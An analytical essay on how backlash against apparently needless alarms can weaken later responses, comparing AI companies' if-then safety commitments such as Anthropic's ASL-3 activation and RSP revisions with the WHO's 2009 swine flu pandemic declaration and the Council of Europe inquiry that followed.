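# How backlash against alarms that look unnecessary weakens later responses to AI risk

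## Triggers, false alarms and the ways backlash can weaken the next response

Several companies that build advanced AI have adopted safety rules of the form "if a model can do X, then Y must be in place". Some protections take months or years to build, so a company that waits for proof of danger may not have them ready when the proof arrives. But if companies act sooner, a rule will sometimes take effect when, in hindsight, no harm seems to have been coming.

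In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards that it calls ASL-3. They limit the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and make the model harder to steal. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* said that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. More than nine months later, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works on that policy at Anthropic, wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Meanwhile, the safeguards had taken up much staff time and blocked some harmless requests. If people decide that an alarm like this was needless, they may make the next one harder to raise or act on it more slowly.

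### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic was acting on an if-then commitment, a rule set in advance under which a specified finding (the "if") requires a specified protective measure (the "then"). The trigger is the finding or decision that puts the "then" into effect. Most triggers in AI are based on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which extra protection becomes necessary, such as being able to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Companies publish these rules in policies called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of the commitments are voluntary, though the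 EU and California have begun to write parts of the practice into law.

Karnofsky helped to devise the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A year later, in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he worked through one commitment in detail. It addressed the danger of a model that could replace a human expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and fewer still would want to. But a model that could answer a beginner's questions, look at photographs of the work and diagnose what had gone wrong would give anyone with access to it an expert's help.

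The commitment begins with a "tripwire", Karnofsky's word for a capability threshold. A model crosses it if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests defining that person as someone with a college education but no relevant expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and a substantial chance as one above 10 percent.

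The ideal test for a dangerous ability would ask novices to make a real weapon with and without the model's help, but nobody can run that experiment. Developers can approximate it with laboratory work on a harmless stand-in, or pay a human expert to play the part of the model over a chat channel and see where the advice helps. Mostly they just ask the model questions that are strictly easier than the real task. It is reassuring if a model fails these questions, but passing them proves rather little, since the model may have memorised similar questions or may know the facts without being able to guide a beginner. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. A model that passed those might still lack the dangerous ability, but its developer would have no practical way left to find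 out, and should arguably act as if the danger were there.

If the model has the ability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who holds the weights can strip out the restrictions. A developer that cannot yet do both should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice means pausing development once the warning signs appear. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development, and slowed work on it until the right safeguards were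 in place.

The safety buffer in if-then commitments bears directly on backlash, because a commitment that works as intended will take effect before the danger has arrived. Karnofsky recommends acting when a model seems near the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it, because tests are imperfect and abilities can jump between them. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort, and aimed for a sixfold safety margin.

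Anthropic's rule also applied when the company could not show that a model was well below the threshold. According to Anthropic's full report on the safeguards, Opus 4 had done clearly better on the key tests than the model before it, which was enough to trigger the rule. This is precautionary activation, which means switching on safeguards because danger cannot be ruled out, without showing that it is present. Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for cases where a company can show neither that risk is low nor that it is high, and he expects companies to spend a long time in it.

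The other feature is cost. Karnofsky reserves if-then commitments for risks whose safeguards are hard or expensive to put in place, on the reasonable ground that a company can adopt the cheap ones as soon as a risk looks plausible. Acting on such a trigger therefore nearly always costs somebody money and gives them a motive to ask whether the expense was necessary.

### Hits, misses and alarms that only look false

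An alarm can turn out in four ways, depending on whether the threat was real and whether the trigger fired.

| | The threat is real | The threat is absent, or far milder than the response assumed |
|---|---|---|
| **The trigger fires in time** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No trigger fires, or it fires too late** | Miss | Correct silence |

Lowering a threshold, or accepting weaker evidence that a model has crossed it, catches some dangers that would otherwise be missed but also causes more false alarms. Raising the threshold does the reverse. Only a better test reduces both errors at once, so with the tests now available somebody has to choose which error to risk more often, and the choice depends on how much harm each would do. Bengio and colleagues call policymakers' version of this choice an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for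 conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Real cases can be hard to place in the table, but Astra is one of the simpler ones. Less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had concluded from further tests that the model did meet the threshold. The August trigger was therefore a hit as far as the ability goes. The finding doesn't establish whether anyone would have used the ability to do serious damage, so a critic could accept it and still think the response excessive.

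Often, observers see only that an alarm sounded and no disaster followed. An apparent false alarm can have different causes. The assessors may have made a mistake, such as misreading a test or ignoring evidence they already had. They may have responded reasonably to a possible threat that turned out not to be real. An assessor who correctly puts the chance of a real threat at one in five, and acts because the harm would be enormous, will look wrong four times out of five without having made any error. Or the response may have prevented the harm. If a chatbot's filter turns away the one user who would have gone on to build a weapon, the public record is the same as if that user had never existed.

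These histories call for different reactions. A mistake is a reason to change the test or the people who run it. A reasonable bet that fails is a reason to do the same again, and a prevented harm is a stronger one. If people respond to all three with the same backlash, they will punish good judgement and successful prevention along with mistakes.

Telling them apart can take years, as the evidence on AI and biology shows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a 2026 laboratory trial, had novices attempt the core steps of producing a virus from cloned genetic material. Four of the 77 who could consult language models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show that the 2025 activation was needless, even though the group with models did slightly worse. The statistical uncertainty runs from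 a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times it, so a serious effect is still possible.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published the same month, found by contrast that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The laboratory trial deserves more weight because the threshold concerns what people can make rather than what they can answer. But the trial is still too small to move the ASL-3 case out of the grey zone.

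### Five channels from backlash to a weaker response

Backlash here means political, public or commercial punishment of those who raised an alarm or acted on it. Responsiveness is how quickly and fully people and institutions act when a later trigger fires, or should fire. A test result leads to a safeguard only if people act on it. Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that developers and governments should show one another the decision processes that turn signals into action, as well as the triggers. Those processes involve different people, and backlash could affect each of them differently, so it may change responsiveness in more than one way.

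After a false alarm, members of the public may heed the next warning less. Researchers can look for this by comparing what people do before and after false alarms. The remedies are to make warnings more accurate and to say more plainly how uncertain each one is. The effect is probably smaller for AI than for storms or epidemics, since most AI safeguards run on a company's own computers and don't require the public to do anything. It matters more for customers who have to put up with blocked requests, and for voters.

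After a backlash, officials may privately demand stronger evidence before raising the next alarm. World Health Organization leaders, for instance, could have done this after the Council of Europe attacked the organization's 2009 swine flu declaration, without changing the written rules. Such a shift is hard to observe because an investigator needs the timing of later decisions, records of the discussion, and some way to exclude other causes of delay. Written criteria would help, as would protection for officials who act reasonably on the evidence they have. The same shift is becoming possible in AI as governments adopt their own thresholds. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), an essay sceptical of the alarm, describes an executive order directing US agencies to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

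After an unpopular decision, lawmakers may take away an official's power to act. Statutes and budgets record such changes, but it is hard to show that the backlash caused them, because the industry concerned may have wanted the power gone long before the decision. The damage lasts longer than when officials only become more cautious, because a cautious official can still act in an emergency, but no evidence is strong enough to replace a missing legal power. Remedies have to come before the power is lost, through how the law defines it and how much political support the official keeps.

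Backlash may lead those who made a commitment to rewrite it. Voluntary frameworks are especially exposed because the company that wrote one can change it. Anthropic did so in February 2026, dropping what many had read as a promise to pause on its own if safeguards were not ready. Critics replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong called that a broken promise. Karnofsky, who led the revision, attributes it mainly to design flaws and not to an outcry over ASL-3, so the episode is evidence that commitments can change easily, but much weaker evidence that backlash changes them. Researchers could test that by comparing successive versions of a policy and the reasons given for them. The remedies are to give outside parties a say in revisions, or to make commitments modest enough that companies will keep them after they are triggered.

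Assessors may also grow reluctant to report that a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's systems lacked the abilities at the next level up, because finding them would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown under the company's policy. He adds that he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. The pressure he describes came from the prospect of a pause or slowdown, not from anger over an earlier alarm, but fear of another backlash would have a similar effect. Vague thresholds make it easier to give in. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, notes that reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon means. This reluctance may also be the hardest problem to detect, since outsiders see no report whether an assessor has avoided a positive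 finding or correctly found that the model is below the threshold. Independent testers who examine the same model and have nothing to lose from a positive finding are both the best source of evidence and the obvious remedy.

Evidence about one channel is therefore a poor guide to the others. People might keep heeding storm warnings after a dozen false alarms even as a legislature weakens the agency that issued them.

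Some people would use triggers sparingly. They argue that burdensome alarms that look needless use up goodwill, so developers and governments should save them for cases where the evidence is strong or the safeguard is affordable. Others would trigger early. They argue that missing a real danger could do so much more harm than a false alarm that a sound policy has to produce many alarms that look false, and that institutions should be built to withstand them. A third group sees backlash as a correction, because it lets the people who bear the burden expose weak evidence, undisclosed interests or excessive measures. In this view, those who raise alarms should respond by fixing these problems.

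## The 2009 swine flu declaration and the Council of Europe's criticism

All three groups can find support for their views in the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, raised its influenza alert to the highest level over a virus from which most patients recovered within a week. Governments spent heavily on vaccine that few of their citizens wanted, and a year later European parliamentarians accused WHO of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason.

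### Two declarations in seven weeks

In March 2009 Mexican health officials noticed outbreaks of flu-like illness when the influenza season should have been ending. La Gloria, a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people in Veracruz, had 444 recorded cases by 6 April. Two children in southern California had caught an influenza virus that local laboratories could not identify. Both recovered, but in mid-April US government scientists found that the virus was new, and on 23 April laboratories in the United States and Canada matched it to samples from Mexico. By the next day Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, most of them unconfirmed, and 59 deaths. Seasonal influenza mainly kills old people, but this virus was making young and previously healthy people severely ill.

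The fullest account of what followed is WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), an outside committee's review of the response. On 25 April WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, consulted an Emergency Committee of experts, who agreed that the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Chan declared one the same day. It was the first under the revised International Health Regulations, a treaty that took effect in 2007 and binds 194 states. To declare a PHEIC, the Director-General must judge that an event is extraordinary, threatens other countries through international spread and may need a coordinated response. The declaration's immediate consequences were modest. Chan asked all countries to watch more closely for unusual outbreaks of flu-like illness and severe pneumonia, and two days later advised them not to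 close their borders.

The pandemic phases belonged to a different system, set out in WHO's guidance on preparing for influenza. On 25 April the committee wanted more information and left the alert at Phase 3. WHO moved to Phase 4 on 27 April and to Phase 5 on 29 April, once the virus was passing between people in two countries of the same WHO region. Phase 6, the top level, also required sustained community outbreaks in at least one country of another region. Its criteria covered how far the virus had spread but not how ill it made people.

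By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases. On 11 June the committee unanimously advised Chan to declare Phase 6, and she did so that evening. She told reporters that she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days, and that most patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully.

People easily confuse the WHO's declaration of a Phase 6 pandemic with its declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), since the same committee advised on both and Director-General Margaret Chan ended both on 10 August 2010. The quarrel in Europe was mainly about Phase 6, while the later argument over Ebola is about a PHEIC.

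### The vaccine contracts behind Phase 6

Large sums of money depended on whether WHO declared phase 6. After the bird flu scare of the mid-2000s, several European governments signed contracts with vaccine manufacturers that would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, by the British member of parliament Flynn (2010), described these as "sleeping contracts". They were if-then commitments like the AI companies' rules, and governments had a similar reason for making them in advance. The first doses took about five months to arrive, so a government that waited to learn how dangerous the virus was could have ended up with no vaccine when it needed it.

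France shows how expensive this could be. It ordered 94 million doses, then cancelled 50 million of them and sold some of the rest abroad. By March 2010, only 5.7 million people in France had been vaccinated. According to Flynn, the final bill for vaccines was €365 million, or about €64 per person vaccinated, and France still held 25 million doses that would expire at the end of the year.

Poland was one of the few European countries that did not buy large quantities of swine flu vaccine. Its Flu Pandemic Committee had defined a high-risk group of two million people and set money aside for their vaccine. But the health minister, Ewa Kopacz, refused the manufacturers' terms, which would have made the government fully responsible for side effects and charged it up to two or three times the price of seasonal vaccine.

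Some of the spending came before Phase 6. On 22 May 2009, almost three weeks before the declaration, the United States ordered $649 million of antigen, the active ingredient of the vaccine, and $283 million of adjuvant, an additive that strengthens the immune response. The journalist Declan Butler, in *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*, reported that the United Kingdom, France, Belgium, Finland, Canada, the Netherlands and Switzerland had also placed large orders weeks before the declaration. Phase 6 did trigger purchases under the contracts that named it, but governments would have done much of the buying without it.

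A more serious problem was that a virus that spread widely but killed few people could set off a response designed for a deadly one. Klaus Stöhr, who ran WHO's pandemic preparedness until 2007, said that the planning he worked on had always assumed a severe event. Moving to Phase 6 meant that WHO wanted governments to start carrying out their plans "whether they thought it was urgent or not".

### The Parliamentary Assembly's inquiry

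The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the European Union, that then had 47 member countries. Its Parliamentary Assembly consists of members of national parliaments. In December 2009 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and outgoing Assembly member, tabled a motion titled "Faked pandemics". The Assembly's health committee gave the inquiry to Flynn, who held two public hearings, visited WHO in Geneva and reported in June 2010.

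On 24 June the Assembly adopted most of Flynn's conclusions as Resolution 1749. Mara (2010) reports in *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* that 60 members voted in favour and one against, with one abstention. Only about a fifth of the Assembly's 318 members took part in the vote.

*Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), a resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, mainly accused WHO of having "vastly overestimated" how serious the pandemic was. Flynn pointed out that British officials had at first announced that they expected about 65,000 deaths, but the country had recorded 360 by January 2010. He also objected that WHO had changed its description of a pandemic in May 2009, just as one was approaching, and had refused to publish the names and interests of the Emergency Committee's members. He asked why WHO had kept its highest alert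 in place after evidence showed that the disease was milder than expected. These criticisms reflected a suspicion that drug companies had influenced the decisions, which Flynn presented only as a possibility.

The parliamentarians warned that a loss of confidence in health authorities "may prove disastrous" if a later pandemic was much more severe. Flynn thought the authorities had cried wolf so often that many people might refuse a vaccine when they needed one. He and his colleagues blamed this danger on WHO's secrecy and exaggeration, and expected openness to remove it.

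But Flynn also wanted the Assembly to encourage governments to "take a more critical stand" towards future pandemic warnings, which amounts to asking them to respond less, at least until a warning has survived more scrutiny. The Assembly left this request out of its resolution. It also did not try to weaken WHO, and even called on member states to keep WHO's funding stable. If the backlash did harm, it was more likely through public distrust and more cautious officials than through WHO losing powers.

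### Did drug companies influence the decision?

Suspicion about drug companies was strengthened most by a joint investigation by the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) examined the experts behind WHO's 2004 guidelines on using vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic. Fred Hayden, who wrote the guidance on antivirals, confirmed that Roche had been paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. Roche makes Tamiflu, one of the drugs that governments went on to stockpile. The experts who wrote two other parts of the guidelines also had financial ties to drug companies. Several of these experts had declared such ties in medical journals and indicated that they had also filled in WHO's declaration forms, but WHO had not published any of these ties with the guidelines.

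Cohen and Carter found the same secrecy around the Emergency Committee. WHO had named only its chair, saying it wanted to protect the members from outside influence. Yet it published the names of those on its standing vaccine committee, who were surely open to the same influence. The journalists identified three of the anonymous advisers, one of whom had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from the vaccine maker GlaxoSmithKline in 2009.

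Other parts of the case against WHO did not hold up. Cohen and Carter wrote that declaring the pandemic had "triggered the contracts", and asked whether the companies had supporters on the committee who pushed for it. They conceded the point when Butler raised the dates of the early orders with them. An accompanying editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, put manufacturers' profits from the vaccines at $7 billion to $10 billion. Fiona Godlee, the *BMJ* editor who wrote it, later told the review committee that such calculations were too high.

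Chan denied the accusation. "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making," she wrote in a letter quoted in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* (Mara, 2010).

The 2011 review found no evidence of malfeasance, and none that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence WHO's advice or decisions. Its members interviewed staff, advisers and industry representatives, and had full access to WHO's internal documents. Critics had some grounds for doubting their independence, since Chan had proposed the review and the Emergency Committee's chair initially sat on the panel. He and a colleague withdrew because of their closeness to WHO's work. But the review's chair, Harvey Fineberg, was unlikely to lead a whitewash, since he had co-written a critical study of the United States' 1976 mass vaccination against a swine flu.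 Flynn quoted that study approvingly.

The timing of Phase 6 is better evidence of officials' motives than anyone's assurances. Officials who wanted to activate contracts would have declared a pandemic as soon as they could defend it, but the WHO review committee found that WHO waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. Flynn's own report describes how China, Britain, Japan and a dozen other countries urged WHO to be very cautious about declaring a pandemic, and no one has documented any pressure in those weeks to declare one sooner.

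The secrecy was still a failing. When WHO finally published the names in August 2010, outsiders learned that five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest. WHO had judged none of these serious enough to exclude anyone. That may have been right, but nobody outside could check it while the decisions still mattered, and the review committee concluded that the secrecy had fed the suspicions WHO wanted to avoid. Flynn's response to the names was milder than his report. He said in a press release that the experts "got it wrong", but added that their task was not easy (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, *As WHO Swine Flu advisors are revealed, PACE rapporteur renews call for*, 2010).

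### The altered description of a pandemic

Until 4 May 2009, a page on WHO's website described influenza pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO staff removed the phrase that day and added on 5 May that pandemics could be mild or severe, without noting either change on the page. Wodarg told the Assembly's first hearing that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had lowered the threshold in this way. WHO replied that the basic definition had never changed.

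Both sides had a point, but Chan applied the rule in WHO's pandemic preparedness guidelines, not the web page. WHO issued the guidelines in 1999 and revised them in 2005 and 2009. Under the 1999 version, WHO would declare a pandemic when a new virus had caused several outbreaks in one country and spread to others, with a pattern of disease that made serious illness and death likely "in at least one segment of the population". WHO told Flynn that this wording did not make severity a requirement, which is a strained reading.

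By 2005, however, four years before the new virus appeared, the formal test for the top level no longer included severity. It required "increased and sustained transmission" in the general population, and severity was only one of several factors that WHO might consider in choosing among the lower phases. The 2009 revision made the test more precise by specifying outbreaks in two regions. WHO posted it on 25 April, unfortunately the same day it declared the PHEIC, but Butler reported WHO's explanation that it had settled the text in February, before anyone knew of the virus.

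Swine flu would probably have met even the 1999 test. Pregnant women, young children and people with chronic lung disease had a higher risk of severe illness, and any of these groups could count as a segment of the population. This makes it hard to defend Wodarg's claim that the declaration depended on the new wording.

The review committee accepted that WHO could reasonably deny having changed its definition, but blamed it for editing the page without notice and for being reluctant to admit its part in the confusion. In July 2009, the media carried the accusation that WHO had rushed to Phase 6 for the industry's benefit. WHO did not respond publicly until 3 December, almost five months later. By then the claim that it had changed its definition had spread widely, and was simple enough to persist despite a technical rebuttal.

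### Counting the dead

Critics most often had in mind a death toll of about 18,000. WHO gave Flynn that figure in the spring of 2010 and explained why it was too low. It included only deaths with a laboratory-confirmed infection, and most people who die of influenza are never tested. Researchers normally estimate influenza deaths afterwards by comparing all deaths in a period with the number expected without the disease.

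The American figures show how large the gap between confirmed and estimated deaths can be. In August 2009, a council of scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 US deaths. According to the review committee, the middle of that range was five times too high, which implies about 12,000 deaths. The United States has less than a twentieth of the world's population, yet its estimated deaths equal two-thirds of the confirmed deaths worldwide.

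In a 2012 modelling study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, Dawood and colleagues estimated that the virus caused about 284,000 deaths worldwide from respiratory and cardiovascular causes in its first year, some 15 times the confirmed count. The other figures below are those that WHO gave Flynn or that he put to WHO.

| | Deaths worldwide |
|---|---|
| Swine flu, laboratory-confirmed by May 2010 | just over 18,000 |
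| Swine flu, modelled for the first 12 months | about 284,000 (range 151,700 to 575,400) |
| Seasonal influenza, average year | 250,000 to 500,000 |
| Pandemic of 1968–69 | about 1 million |
| WHO's "relatively conservative" figure for a future pandemic | 2 million to 7.4 million |
| Pandemic of 1918–19 | over 40 million |

These estimates come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little. Still, swine flu probably killed about as many people as an ordinary influenza season and far fewer than the planners had feared. Even the low end of the planners' range was seven times the central estimate.

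The death total does not show how young many of the victims were. In the United States, 87 percent of the deaths were among people under 65. A child's risk of death was seven times as high as in a typical season, and a working-age adult's was twelve times as high. Older people were largely spared, partly because many had some immunity, probably from related viruses that had circulated long before. Flynn told the Assembly that the pandemic had been milder than seasonal flu. This was roughly true for older people but badly wrong for younger people, and a death at 30 means the loss of far more years of life than a death at 80.

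### How far "overreaction" was a fair verdict

WHO's declaration of Phase 6 was correct about the virus's spread, and the rules then in force left WHO little choice. Its leaders did not describe the disease as a catastrophe when they declared Phase 6, and a month earlier WHO's website had noted that outside Mexico the virus tended to cause "very mild illness in otherwise healthy people". But the alert level did not indicate severity, and governments and newspapers paid more attention to the level than to the qualifications. WHO made this worse by stopping its routine press conferences after the declaration, when people most needed an explanation of what the level meant.

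The vaccine orders look excessive in hindsight, at least in the richer countries. Keiji Fukuda, who led WHO's influenza response, defended them in evidence to the Assembly. He argued that officials had to act under great scientific uncertainty, and that a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine was preferable to a severe one with too little. This is the usual argument for accepting false alarms, and the evidence from the spring of 2009 supports it. Of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. The review committee judged that severity was still very uncertain well after countries had to order vaccine.

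Part of the surplus also arose because planners had cautiously assumed that each person would need two doses. Trials later showed that one was usually enough, so this assumption alone could leave a country with twice the vaccine it needed. Weak demand added to the surplus, as only about 10 percent of people in Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Ireland had taken the vaccine by December 2009.

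We cannot tell from the outcome whether Poland's refusal was shrewd, although it looks so by comparison. Kopacz may have judged the risk well, or she may have taken a dangerous gamble and been lucky. If the virus had become more lethal that winter, the same decision would probably have led to an inquiry into the refusal itself.

Critics have a stronger case about the months that followed. Stöhr thought WHO had missed the signs from the southern hemisphere's winter in mid-2009, when it could have revised its message. WHO kept Phase 6 in force until August 2010. Fukuda argued in January that another large wave was still possible, and in June the Emergency Committee still thought it too early to stand down. The delay hurt WHO's credibility more than government budgets, because governments did not wait for WHO to act. CIDRAP News' *Health officials, experts reject 'false pandemic' charges* (2010)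 reported in January that the United Kingdom, France and Germany were already cutting their vaccine orders.

In much of the world the response was too small and too late. Donated vaccine became available to poorer countries only in late February 2010, after months of negotiation over legal agreements. By the end of May it had reached 19 of the 44 eligible African countries. Dawood and colleagues estimated that about half of all deaths were in Africa and South-East Asia. Many of the people at greatest risk had no vaccine while France had millions of spare doses.

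In the terms used for AI triggers, the 2009 alarm was a hit on spread and a false alarm on severity. Prevention is unlikely to explain the low death toll, since most of the vaccine arrived late and few people took it. WHO attributed the low toll mainly to the properties of the virus and the low infection rate among the elderly. The early vaccine purchases were mostly a reasonable bet, although the pandemic turned out to be less severe than feared. WHO's mistakes were hiding the names, making the edit without announcing it, and using an alert scale that did not measure severity. These mistakes did not cause the vaccine surplus, but they made an honest misjudgement look corrupt.

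The two inquiries gave governments very different advice. Flynn wanted them to be more sceptical of the next warning. Fineberg's committee thought the world had been lucky, and concluded that it was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic" or any similar emergency. The committee recommended a reserve force of health workers and an emergency fund of at least $100 million. Governments had both sets of advice nearly three years before Ebola broke out in West Africa.

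## The case for using triggers sparingly

Flynn expected openness to restore trust in health authorities. But even an honest and open alarm can damage the credibility of those who raise it if the threat turns out to be mild. People who take this worry seriously think those who raise alarms should save costly responses for cases where the evidence will persuade others and the safeguards are achievable.

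Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, raised this worry about AI in a 2023 forum post. Leading AI scientists and company heads had begun to warn publicly of human extinction, and he feared that the warnings had been "too successful too soon". The public was hearing that the danger was close, but he thought it was probably more than ten years off. By 2028 the politicians who had taken up the cause might look silly, just as the real danger approached and their support mattered most. He did not call the warnings wrong, but he wanted the people giving them to be franker about the uncertain timing, and he wanted someone to plan for the possible embarrassment to those politicians.

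One reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would conclude that anyone had cried wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument, and rapid progress since then has made it stronger. But it applies only to general warnings about AI. A company that stops work because of one model may look foolish if that model proves harmless, however impressive the technology is.

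### Why a pause might look like crying wolf

The fullest argument for using triggers sparingly is Karnofsky's February 2026 defence of version 3 of Anthropic's RSP. He now thinks he misjudged the timing of if-then commitments. He had imagined that AI would cross a single risk threshold, early enough for a company to stop before it had endangered anyone but late enough for its warnings to persuade governments to act. Under METR's 2023 proposal, if reckless rivals continued past the threshold, a cautious company could continue too, provided it said openly that its work was no longer safe and pressed governments to act.

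Karnofsky now expects a wide grey zone instead of a single line. A company that has to pause when it enters that zone must therefore stop before it has evidence that would convince anyone else.

Karnofsky thinks a pause by Anthropic alone, without proof of danger, would probably backfire. Some companies not far behind it would treat the pause as an opportunity, and would find it easier to raise money and recruit. Politicians would see that the other companies had carried on without disaster, and Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist". It would also lose its lead, which Karnofsky considers a source of influence because, as in a game, an offer of a draw is most credible when it comes from the player who is winning.

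He thinks a pause could become justified, and has described the circumstances in a private document. But they depend on the political climate and on who would find the evidence convincing, and he doubts he could turn them into a rule in advance.

Part of this argument does not depend on backlash, since even a widely admired pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals carried on. The claim about crying wolf is a forecast of how politicians and the public would react, and Karnofsky supports it mainly with his own reading of the politics. He had no direct evidence because no frontier company had tried a long unilateral pause when he wrote.

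### Large costs and the pressure on assessors

Karnofsky wants companies to get as much risk reduction as they can "per unit of business pain". He writes that he has no special concern for profits, but he thinks safeguards that burden companies heavily but reduce risk only modestly harm safety. Such safeguards take up the time of the people who care most about safety. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, and a wide range of people may come to dislike safety policies altogether.

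He still allows for acting in the grey zone when the safeguard is achievable. Anthropic's target for its filters against weapons advice was ambitious but turned out to be achievable. He counts the filters as a partial success because the company would not have made them so hard to evade without the RSP, though he is unsure they were worth all the effort.

Most people took the next levels of Anthropic's old policy to require protecting model weights against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. RAND, an American research organisation that has set out five levels of security for model weights, says the highest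 is not currently possible.

According to Karnofsky, the goal was so distant that it stopped motivating people. They could gamble on long shots, or make small improvements and hope that the threshold would not be reached. The goal's distance also contributed to the pressure on assessors to find that no threshold had been crossed, since finding that one had been could have hurt the company badly for little visible public benefit.

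Such pressure matters most when a finding depends on judgement, as Anthropic's increasingly did. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its policy change log that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing that threshold required only a written case that the company had dealt with the risks. The same uncertainty would have had much more serious consequences at the higher thresholds, which might have required a pause.

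The strongest argument for restraint is that a severe commitment can make assessors reluctant to report that a threshold has been crossed. If they hesitate, the promised pause never comes and the public believes it has a protection that it lacks. Karnofsky is not a neutral source, since he works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. But a company gains nothing by admitting that its risk assessments were under pressure, so his account of that pressure deserves more trust than his forecast of how a pause would look.

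### What version 3 changed

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many read this as a promise to pause, though the policy always included an exception. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency". From 2024 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection.

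Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards are not ready at a threshold** | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general promise to pause; delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| **Existing ASL-3 safeguards** | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
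| **Protection of weights against state-backed theft** | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| **Plans for better safeguards** | Broad standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, "not hard commitments" |
| **Public account of risk** | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

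The two remaining promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse. Both conditions are hard to meet because companies know little about each other's unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies.

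*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards and could relax them if its rivals had weaker ones. It now begins with less demanding ones and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if it adds little to the danger from other companies' models. If Anthropic relies heavily on the comparison with those models to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. Later revisions softened the impression that the company had ruled out pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) states an intent that the company "would strongly consider pausing"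 in other situations as well.

### Anticipated backlash as a cause

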